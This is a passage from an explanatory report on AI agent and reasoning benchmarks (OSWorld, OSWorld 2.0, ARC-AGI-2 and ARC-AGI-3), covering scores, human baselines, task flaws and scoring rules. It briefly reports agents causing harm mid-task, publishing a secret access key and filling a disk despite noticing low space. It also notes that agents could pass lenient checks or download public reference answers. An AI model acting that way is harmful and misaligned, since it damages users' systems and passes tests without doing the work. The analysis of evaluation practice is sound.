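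Single models passed the students' score of 72.36% in spring 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6's official score is just below the students'. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a collection of published scores, lists it just above, at 72.5%, a difference of one or two tasks from the official score. Wizwand and LLM Stats, another site that collects scores, both list OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 75%, but it has no official result. In April, two single models officially scored above 72.36%. One of them was Holo3, which the French company H Company trained specifically to operate computers.

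Most official scores come from one run. When a system was run several times, the standard deviation of its scores was usually between half a point and two points, so small leads over people or other systems could easily be chance. Claude Fable 5's 14-point lead is far too large for that. The model worked from screenshots alone, without the accessibility tree or a separate way to run code, although screenshots had been the weakest form of input in 2024.

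The step limit rose from 15 to 100 over the same period, which accounts for some of the progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. But a higher limit helps only models that can recover from their mistakes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older model, went from 4.4% with 15 steps to 5.0% with 100.

### What the tasks require

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed OSWorld when the best scores were close to 70%. One reviewer classified every task, and a second checked a random sample.

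They found the tasks realistic but mostly short. Half need no more than about six clicks, text entries or keyboard commands if done efficiently, and only 12% need more than 20. A typical task is to fill the background of an open picture with green. In one of the longest, the agent needs 104 actions to mark multiple-choice exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

| Finding | Share of tasks |
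|---|---|
| Can be done entirely by typing commands in a terminal | about 15% |
| Code can replace much of the intended clicking | about a further 30% |
| Seriously faulty | about 10% |
| Depend on live websites | about 10% |

Almost half of OSWorld's tasks need little or no clicking. To fill each blank cell with the value above it, a person would use the spreadsheet program, but an agent can write a short script that edits the file. The result is just as useful to the person who asked. However, a higher score may come from better programming rather than better use of menus and buttons, which is what most people imagine when they hear that an AI system can operate a computer. Systems that could run code scored considerably higher than those that could only click.

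The faults Epoch AI found were still present after the repair. In one task, the reference answer for an average price was wrong. In another, the agent must find rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script requires pick-up and return at noon, which the request doesn't mention. In a third, the agent must zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet at 260%, but the script accepts any lower zoom level, even an unreadable 10%.

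About one task in ten is seriously faulty, so a score of 86% is probably close to the highest that a competent agent can reach by doing the tasks properly. The exact limit is unclear, because an agent can pass a task whose checking script is too lenient, and because XLANG Lab has continued to correct tasks. Epoch AI found that the wording of about 10% of tasks had changed even after July 2025, which it considers unusual for a benchmark of this kind. Two scores from different months may therefore not be for the same test.

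Ambiguous tasks were harder to count. One task is to align "the first textbox" on a slide, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on some slides the box is part of a group. The two reviewers disagreed about whether this task was fair. Ambiguity could affect more than the 28% of tasks they gave as an upper limit. They based that limit on students' 72% success rate, but a student can succeed at an ambiguous task by guessing correctly what the request means. Guessing well is useful in an assistant, but it's a different skill from operating software.

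The tasks and their reference files are also public, and the virtual machines are connected to the internet, so an agent could in principle download the finished file instead of producing it. Epoch AI knew of no case in which an agent had done so.

### Agents on users' own tasks

If much of OSWorld rewards writing code, an agent that does well on it might do less well on the tasks people ask for. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting users set the tasks. A user chose Windows or Ubuntu, opened the files and websites the task needed, and wrote a request. Two anonymous agents then attempted it on identical machines. The user watched recordings of both, said which was better, and judged whether each had done the task correctly.

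The study collected 2,201 usable votes on 12 agents from 1,058 people, most of them paid participants who had used AI chatbots before. The researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The chance that users prefer agent A to agent B is

*1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))*

so equal ratings mean an even chance, and a lead of 100 points means 64%.

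| Agent | OSWorld-Verified, 100 steps | Rating by users | Correct, according to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAct-1 | 59.9% | 1043 | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% | 1167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 1140 | 52.3% |

CoAct-1, which combines clicking with code, had the top score on OSWorld in the summer of 2025, but it came fifth on users' own tasks. Its rating on those tasks implies that users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 about two times out of three.

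Wang and colleagues found that CoAct-1 was competitive on technical requests such as fixing code, and its successful runs took only about three steps on average. On more ordinary requests, it often used code where clicking would have worked better. The researchers also divided 1,000 of the users' tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's. The agents ranked differently in the two groups, and ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's.

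This is decent evidence that OSWorld scores carry over poorly to other tasks, but it has weaknesses. CoAct-1 received only 110 votes, so its 41.8% could easily be nine points too high or too low. Users judged the agents from screen recordings, which don't show work done through code, and this may have counted against CoAct-1. Users also cared about more than the result. They preferred agents that asked one or two questions during a task to agents that asked none or many, whereas an OSWorld agent has nobody to ask.

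All 12 agents date from 2025 or earlier, and no human did the users' tasks for comparison. So the study can't show whether the models that now beat the students on OSWorld would also beat them on requests like these.

### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its partners released a much harder successor in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. To avoid problems caused by changing websites, the team built its own versions of 31 services, including email, banking and team chat.

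One task is to submit a travel expense claim. The agent has to read the company's instructions, find the right amounts among receipts, match them with bank charges and fill in an old-fashioned web form. The form requires employee details that appear only in a previous report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim. Two records also conflict, and the agent should ask the user about this before submitting. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

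A single pass or fail would give little information about such long tasks, so each has a list of checkpoints, 27 on average. *Full completion* is the share of tasks in which the agent satisfies every checkpoint. The *partial score* is the average share of credit the agent earns per task. The two can differ widely. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, it would complete only 25% of tasks. Real checkpoints are not independent, but the calculation shows how much a few small mistakes can lower the full completion rate.

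The first three rows of the next table are launch results from the XLANG Lab paper, with a limit of 500 steps. The other rows are results as of early December 2026 from *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a data company that worked on the project.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
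| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.25% | 69.56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, so its success rate was three quarters lower on the longer tasks. Each attempt cost about $72. The models that the researchers compared by task length completed at best 20% to 24% of the shortest tasks and none of the tasks that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

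The agents forgot conditions in the request, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. These errors had replaced inaccurate clicking as the main problem. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes. Some also caused harm that the original OSWorld scripts would probably have missed. In one case an agent published a project with a secret access key still in it, and in another an agent filled the disk with audio files although it had noticed that space was short.

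Full completion has more than doubled since June, though the exact gain is uncertain. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 at its maximum effort setting twice, at 44.33% and 31.43%. Steel, which keeps its own list, gives Muse Spark 1.3 only 32.0%. Steel warns that published scores are based on different benchmark releases, step limits and grading methods, which may fully explain a small gap between two models.

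*OSWorld 2.0* does not include a human success rate in its main results. Two people worked through each task from start to finish before the team accepted it, but this check doesn't measure how often a skilled person would pass every checkpoint on the first attempt. That rate might be well below 100%. For example, someone with a 98% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints would fully complete about 58% of tasks.

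People and machines can at least be compared on time. OpenAI reports that its newer model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in simulations at about 40 minutes per task, less than half the human median time. That score is almost identical to the students' 72.36% on the original benchmark, but it must be a partial score, because OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% on the same measure. This is close to Sol's partial score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard and more than twice its rate of full completion.

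## 2025: ARC-AGI-2 and harder static puzzles

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after o3's results on the first version. It kept the same format but made the rules harder to find, whereas OSWorld 2.0 is harder than the original OSWorld mainly because its tasks are much longer.

### Several rules at once

Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks have a single rule that a person can see almost at once, such as that objects fall down. Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 tasks to combine rules. One task shows coloured objects and a framed area with holes. The test-taker has to crop the grid to the frame, resize the objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one ended up, so the test-taker has to place them in order.

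Some rules depend on context. In one task, the test-taker stacks shapes at the side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline determines which side.

In other tasks, part of the grid works as a key. One task contains a few small coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes, and some other shapes with holes. If the rectangle with two holes is red, every shape with two holes must turn red. The test-taker has to notice that each rectangle is a symbol showing which colour to give the shapes with the same number of holes.

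No leading reasoning model had solved this task when ARC Prize (2025) announced the benchmark. The models checked for symmetry and mirror images but did not treat the rectangles as symbols. People may have an advantage here beyond Core Knowledge, because they have seen colour keys on maps and charts.

ARC Prize also removed every test task that an entry in the 2020 competition had solved, because brute-force search was enough to solve those. The winning 2020 program scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

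Better searches still solve some of the tasks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program without any neural network that solves 16 of the 120 public test tasks (13.33%) for $0.000035 each. It looks for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations, using pattern detectors based on Core Knowledge to guide the search.

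### How 100% and 60% can both be true

The only official human baseline for ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks came from the two testers. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested candidate tasks on 407 people in 90-minute sessions in a San Diego conference room. Participants received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each task they solved. None of the traits they reported, including occupation, programming skill and mathematical background, clearly predicted how well they did, which suggests that the tasks don't reward specialist knowledge.

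A candidate task advanced only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two tries. About a third of the candidates had more than one test grid, so a task could advance at this stage even if people solved only part of it. In a final check, two outside testers completed every task in the three 120-task test sets.

The study produced several human figures:

| Human figure | What it counts |
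|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks in the test sets that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts, grouped by task, after selection |
| 66% | Successful attempts at individual test grids, after selection |
| 62% | Successful attempts at all candidate test grids, including those later dropped |
| 60% | Individual average in the launch announcement |

The 100% human baseline describes the panel as a whole, and the rule for selecting tasks guarantees it even if people fail 40% of the time. The typical participant tried about 33 test grids, so the study can't show whether any one person could solve all 120 tasks in a set.

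The rule also lets in some tasks that few people can do. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it. "Solvable by humans" therefore means only that some ordinary people can do a task.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, argues that even 60% is too high an estimate of the average person's score on the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to score commercial models. According to a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper, an average of about 4.8 people solved each of these tasks. The launch announcement reported that 9 or 10 people tried each task, which would make the individual average 53% or lower.

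This estimate depends heavily on how many people tried each task. The paper reports 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or only about 7.3 per grid. A figure of 4.8 solvers out of 7.3 would be 66%. The individual average for the semi-private set is therefore probably between 50% and 66%.

The way the foundation ran the sessions may also have lowered the average. Participants had a fixed time and earned money for each success, so they had an incentive to skip hard puzzles quickly. The researchers counted any task that someone viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so many of the failures may be puzzles that people skipped.

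The usual figures for time, which imply that ARC-AGI-2 tasks take people ten times as long as ARC-AGI-1 tasks, are also not well supported. *ARC-AGI-3* gives about 300 seconds per task for ARC-AGI-2 and 30 for ARC-AGI-1. But Chollet and colleagues report an average of 2.7 minutes (162 seconds) for the people in their study, whose 515 sessions of 90 minutes each allow at most about 3.5 minutes per attempted test grid. The hardest tasks may well take five minutes, but online workers had already needed about three minutes for easy ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

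### From single digits to 95.8%

In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported no score above 3%, and they regarded anything under 5% as noise. The table shows scores from launch onward. Most come from ARC Prize's reports, including the latest score, which is from its *Results*. The score for xAI's Grok 4 comes from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and the one for GPT-5.2 comes from the LessWrong post.

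| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | People, individual average | 60% | $17 |
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0% | $0.29 |
| March 2025 | o3 preview, lower setting | about 4% (estimate) | about $200 (estimate) |
| Summer 2025 | Grok 4 | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| November 2025 | NVARC (competition winner) | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
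| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | not listed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not listed |

The $17 for people consists mostly of attendance fees. ARC Prize thinks that people could do the tasks for $2 to $5 each.

AI systems reached the lowest estimate of the average individual's score in December 2025, nine months after the launch. That month, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 scored 75% with a harness from the startup Poetiq, at under $8 per task. This score exceeded every estimate, but it was on the public tasks. Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer, then reached 85%.

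Poetiq's harness is an example of what *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls a refinement loop. In one common form, a model proposes a rule for the puzzle, the software tests the rule on the demonstrations, and the model revises it in response to the errors. Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points but made each task cost 38 times as much. GPT-5.2 soon reached nearly the same score at a sixteenth of the loop's cost per task.

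GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% corresponds to 115 of the 120 tasks. This is far above any individual average but below the panel baseline of 100%. The LessWrong post had predicted that no system would score above 95%, partly because some tasks might have several reasonable answers. The other leading models from autumn 2026 are within a few points of GPT-6.2, so ARC-AGI-2 is now nearly saturated.

### What competitors could do for $50

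The 2025 competition winner scored lower, at 24.03%, but under much stricter conditions. Each entry had to attempt 240 hidden tasks in 12 hours on four modest graphics processors, without internet access. Entries therefore had three minutes and about $0.20 per task, and could not use the large commercial models.

NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, used a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. The team trained it on many artificial puzzles and added test-time training, the method that won in 2024.

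CompressARC, a much smaller system in the same year's competition, had no such practice. It starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. With 76,000 parameters, it solved at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only 4% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy, while human-like efficiency would need new scientific ideas. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks eleven months later. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

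*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. The hardware and time limit were the same as in 2025, so each task probably still cost about $0.20, far less than people cost. Several copies of an open model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another stage inspects and revises their answers. Much of the work went into compressing the 176-billion-parameter model to fit on the permitted processors.

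The efficiency gap has closed, at least in running costs. But those figures exclude the cost of training the underlying models, and training counts as experience under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

### Gemini 3 and the colour code

ARC Prize saw one sign of such experience while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presents grids as digits and doesn't mention colours or the name of the benchmark. Yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in its reasoning, and these are the colours that 3 and 6 stand for in ARC tasks.

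The model must have learned this code in training, because it can't be inferred from the digits. It could have learned it without seeing the hidden tasks, since the code appears in the public tasks and in a lot of software and writing about them. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model. They believed this helped models solve the tasks, but could not measure how much or tell whether developers had trained for the benchmark on purpose.

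A model can benefit from such training without memorising any answers. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple method:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the ARC format.
2. It tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the solutions.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and the cycle starts again.

This could produce millions of practice puzzles. Suppose a puzzle consists of a scene, a way of choosing objects in it and an action to apply to them. With 50 options for each part, there are 125,000 combinations. A hidden task in which the objects inside a box must turn green may be new, but a model that has practised most of the combinations hardly needs to adapt to it. Private test sets prevent a model from memorising answers, but they offer little protection against this kind of practice if the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones.

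Learning a format can also be ordinary preparation. ARC Prize publishes 1,000 training tasks for this purpose, and its launch announcement compares practising on them to learning the symbols of school mathematics before solving equations. People have years of practice at looking at pictures, while a model has to reconstruct a picture from rows of digits. A model that has learned to read this format may only be making up for that disadvantage.

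The colour code fits this milder explanation, since knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. Practice on millions of similar puzzles is harder to defend as preparation, because ARC-AGI was supposed to test how well a system handles unfamiliar rules. No one can say which explanation accounts for more of the rise in scores until developers disclose how much of this practice their models have had.

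One experiment gives a rough idea of how much models depend on the format. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" and tested GPT-5.2 at medium effort. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2's. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so the change should not have mattered, but the model solved about a third fewer ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

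The researchers took this as a sign that models had overfitted to the digits, relying on details of their training data that do not generalize. But it was a small preliminary test of one model. Grids of digits are also common outside ARC, so a model might read punctuation marks less accurately even if it had never trained on an ARC task.

### Correct grids from unintended rules

The main part of the same study, first released in October 2025, tested whether models find the rules that the puzzle designers intended. It used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format. These cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported ConceptARC scores of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4.

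Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked three reasoning models for both the output grid and the rule in words. They then sorted the rules into those that matched the designer's idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and those that were wrong. For the human comparison, they used people's unpublished answers from the original ConceptARC study.

In one puzzle, the solution is to remove the top and bottom objects, and a human participant described it in almost those words. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the arbitrary number that stood for each shape's colour, and removed the first two. This worked on the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 used a similarly odd rule about numbers but got the right answer.

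These are the results at medium reasoning effort, when the models could also run Python code:

| | Correct grids, text version | Correct grids, image version | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Intended rule stated, image version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 27% (text) | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 28% (text) | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 19% (text) | 14.4% |
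| People | not tested | 73% | 7% (images) | not comparable |

The 73% for people counts only their first try, which probably explains why it is lower than the 91% from 2023. By this measure, o3 did slightly better than people when it was given the puzzles as text. But more than a quarter of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers had not intended, so its accuracy overstated how often it had found the intended rule.

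On images, by contrast, the models produced few correct grids but stated the intended rule more often than they applied it correctly. For example, they often misjudged the size of the grid. Without Python to analyse the images, o3 scored only 5.6%. Low scores on the image version therefore reflect difficulty reading the images more than difficulty reasoning.

The comparison with people is less direct than it appears in the table. People saw the puzzles as pictures, while models received them as digits, and a person who had to work from digits might also notice patterns in the numbers. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids, and they had no human rules for incorrect ones. A model's stated rule might also differ from how it solved the puzzle, although the rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases the team checked.

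All three models date from the first half of 2025, and nobody has repeated this analysis of stated rules on the models that now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) approached the question differently, using 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. A model that has found a general rule should get all ten right. The best open model they tested solved 63.5% of the test grids, but every model solved all ten on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

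If a model had an independent 63.5% chance on each grid, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The models therefore seem to have found a working rule for some puzzles, while on many others they solved only some of the grids. Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity was similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the scenes and rules were quite different. This is evidence against pure memorisation of puzzles, but it doesn't show where the abstractions came from, since extensive practice on generated tasks could also produce them.

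## 2026: ARC-AGI-3 and learning by acting

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles present all the evidence from the start. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions, so players have to gather the evidence by pressing buttons and watching what happens.

The Foundation also made a smaller share of ARC-AGI-3 public, because it believed that models had been trained on huge numbers of puzzles resembling those in the first two versions. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one, but the Foundation published only 25 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games and split the rest evenly between a semi-private and a fully private set. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the mechanics of the hidden games overlap little with those of the public ones.

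### The games

Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. As in the earlier versions, models receive the grid as text.

Each game has at least six levels, which the player must complete in order. Level 1 is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with something new. In the game ar25, for example, level 1 involves mirrored movement, and in level 2 the axis of the mirror can move too.

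The developers again relied only on Core Knowledge and avoided even conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game different. If one program could solve two games with less than half the code of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. Beyond the tutorial levels, a player who acts at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

The Foundation says the games test four abilities, which another game, cd82, illustrates. One key rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to recreate a pattern at the top left of the screen. *Exploration* means trying the keys to find out what they do. *Modelling* means working out the general rule that the container's direction determines which side gets the paint. *Goal-setting* means realising, without being told, that the pattern at the top left is the target. *Planning and execution*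 means choosing the right series of turns and dips, and changing course if something unexpected happens.

The score does not distinguish between these abilities. A model that never guesses the goal of cd82 and a model that guesses it but plans badly both get zero, and only a recording of the game shows the difference.

### How the scoring works

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. Every key press or click counts as an action, but thinking does not.

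For each level, the human number is the median among the people who completed that level. The level score is

*the smaller of 1.15 and (human actions ÷ AI actions)²*

The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, apply it after squaring, so no level can score more than 115%. A model reaches that limit when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline, and using even fewer does not raise its score.

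Each game's score is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so later levels count for more. This score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The overall score is the average across games.

If a person needs 10 actions for a level and a model needs 20, the model scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%. A model that needed twice the human number of actions on every level of every game would also score 25% overall, even though it had completed every level.

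Suppose a game has five levels and a model completes only the first three, in exactly as many actions as the human baseline. It scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 6 ÷ 15 = 40%. If it had used fewer actions and scored 115% on each of those levels, its weighted average would be 46%, but the limit on the game score would keep its score at 40%.

A model that finishes a game can still get a perfect score without matching the human baseline on every level, because the extra 15% can make up for a weaker level. For example, a model that scores 115% on the first four levels and takes nearly 20% more actions than the human baseline on the fifth gets 100% for the game.

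The Foundation limits costs by stopping a model once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. A completed level therefore scores at least 4%.

### How many people finished the games

The Foundation tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458.

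Participants came for a 90-minute session and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, although they could restart the current level. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes and ended the attempt after 30. Participants got the same short prompt as the models, and nobody told them the study had anything to do with AI.

From 414 candidate games, the Foundation kept only those that at least two of about ten people finished. It has published results for the 25 public games, of which these are examples:

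| Game | People who played | Finished all levels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

People therefore finished 42% of the games they started, or 45% excluding lp85, which had many more players than any other game. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is also true, because at least two people finished each one. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% figure is a panel baseline, and the rule for choosing games guarantees it.

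The 42% completion rate excludes partial success, which was common. In bp35, only two people completed all nine levels, but four others completed eight. People also had little reason to persist with a hard game when they could earn $5 by finishing an easier one. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, far short of the time limit, so better incentives might have raised the completion rate.

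The Foundation has not published an average RHAE for people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average participant scored 48% on the public games. In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user made a rougher estimate of 40% to 80% from the Foundation's graphs. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* claims that people reliably score above 90%. This is hard to believe because more than half of all attempts ended before the last level.

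These estimates may not apply to the hidden games that determine official scores. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as much easier for both people and AI, but the Foundation's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Until the Foundation publishes human results for the semi-private games, outsiders can't tell whether the average person would score above or below 42% on them.

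### The April change to the baseline

At launch, the human baseline for each level came from the second-best of the ten people who tried the game, and scores on each level were capped at 100%. Critics objected that this was a demanding standard to present as ordinary human performance, especially because the formula squared the ratio of human to model actions. If the second-best person completed a level in 10 actions and the median person who completed it took 15, a model that also took 15 would have scored only 44%.

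The Foundation defends the squaring by arguing that a model shouldn't get half marks for taking twice as many actions as a person. It wanted to penalise brute force, in which a system tries actions until something works. But on 14 April 2026 (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026), it changed the baseline from the second-best person to the median of those who completed the level. It also raised the maximum level score to 115%.

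ARC Prize gave two reasons. The first was that one lucky player could set a standard that nobody could match by reasoning. In at least one level, the player had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong guess ruled out finishing in the fewest possible actions. The second was that a player could easily beat the human baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%, because strong results on the other levels could not make up for a slightly weak one.

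The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point. momom2 complained that human performance still counts as 100% by definition, whatever share of people finish a game, and that squaring and heavy weights for late levels make the score informative only for models close to human level. This describes the formula fairly. A model that goes from failing every level to completing the first two levels of every game has learned a lot, but its score barely rises.

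### Below 1%

Under the revised rules, the best models scored below 1% on the semi-private games at launch: Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. Much simpler programs had done better in a preview competition in summer 2025, although on only three hidden games. The winner, a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58%.

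The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The Foundation reviewed 160 recordings of the models' games and the accompanying reasoning, and found three common kinds of failure.

In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but never worked out why it mattered. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that one key rotated the container and by step 6 that another applied paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated one game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks.

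Finally, a model could complete a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed level 1 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. Level 1 could be completed despite this mistake, but level 2 required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model kept applying its wrong theory until the end.

These recordings also show how much the scoring formula contributed to the low scores. In ar25, Opus 4.7 completed only the first of eight levels and scored 0.15%, which implies that it took a little over four times as many actions as the human baseline. If the formula didn't square efficiency, the model would have scored about 0.65%. Even with perfect efficiency on level 1, it would have scored only 2.8%, because that level has one thirty-sixth of the weight. The formula lowered the score, but the model's main problem was that it got stuck on level 2.

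### Why the Foundation barred harnesses

The Foundation kept its official harness simple because, it argued, a specially built harness contains its developers' ideas about how to play, so the score partly measures the developers' intelligence. People took the test without preparation, and a generally intelligent machine should be able to do the same.

The Foundation supported this with an experiment. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and the Foundation then tested it on the other games, which the researchers had not seen. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game tr87, but the score stayed at 0% in bp35. The Foundation concluded that models could read the grid well enough, since they could win with the right strategy, and that success with a special harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

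The first conclusion is convincing, but the second is weaker than it looks. The 97.1% was on tr87, which is not among the three games that *ARC-AGI-3* lists as the harness's targets, although The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes it as a known game. So the harness apparently carried over to one unfamiliar game but not to another. The game it failed on was also very hard, and only 2 of 14 people finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87.

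The Duke harness was fairly general too, because it gave the model a way to run code but no rules for particular games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a list of mostly self-reported results, lists a March score of 50.2% for it on the public games. By the end of July, three other harnesses had reached 99% or more, one of them for $400 in total. In several of these, the model writes a simulation of the game, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan.

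Scores on public games are weak evidence, since developers can study the games in advance. To show this, the Foundation released a harness that gets a perfect score by replaying human solutions. Still, a ban on all harnesses also excluded tools that any software developer would give a model. momom2 compared the ban to forbidding models from reasoning step by step on ARC-AGI-1. The Foundation expected the best ideas from harnesses to become part of models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning.

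### The jump in July

Scores on the semi-private games then rose very quickly. Most of the figures in this table come from ARC Prize's list of results.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own memory features | 99.9% |
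| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record at the one effort setting ARC Prize had time to test. It finished five public games that no model had finished before in official tests. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning. For instance, Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

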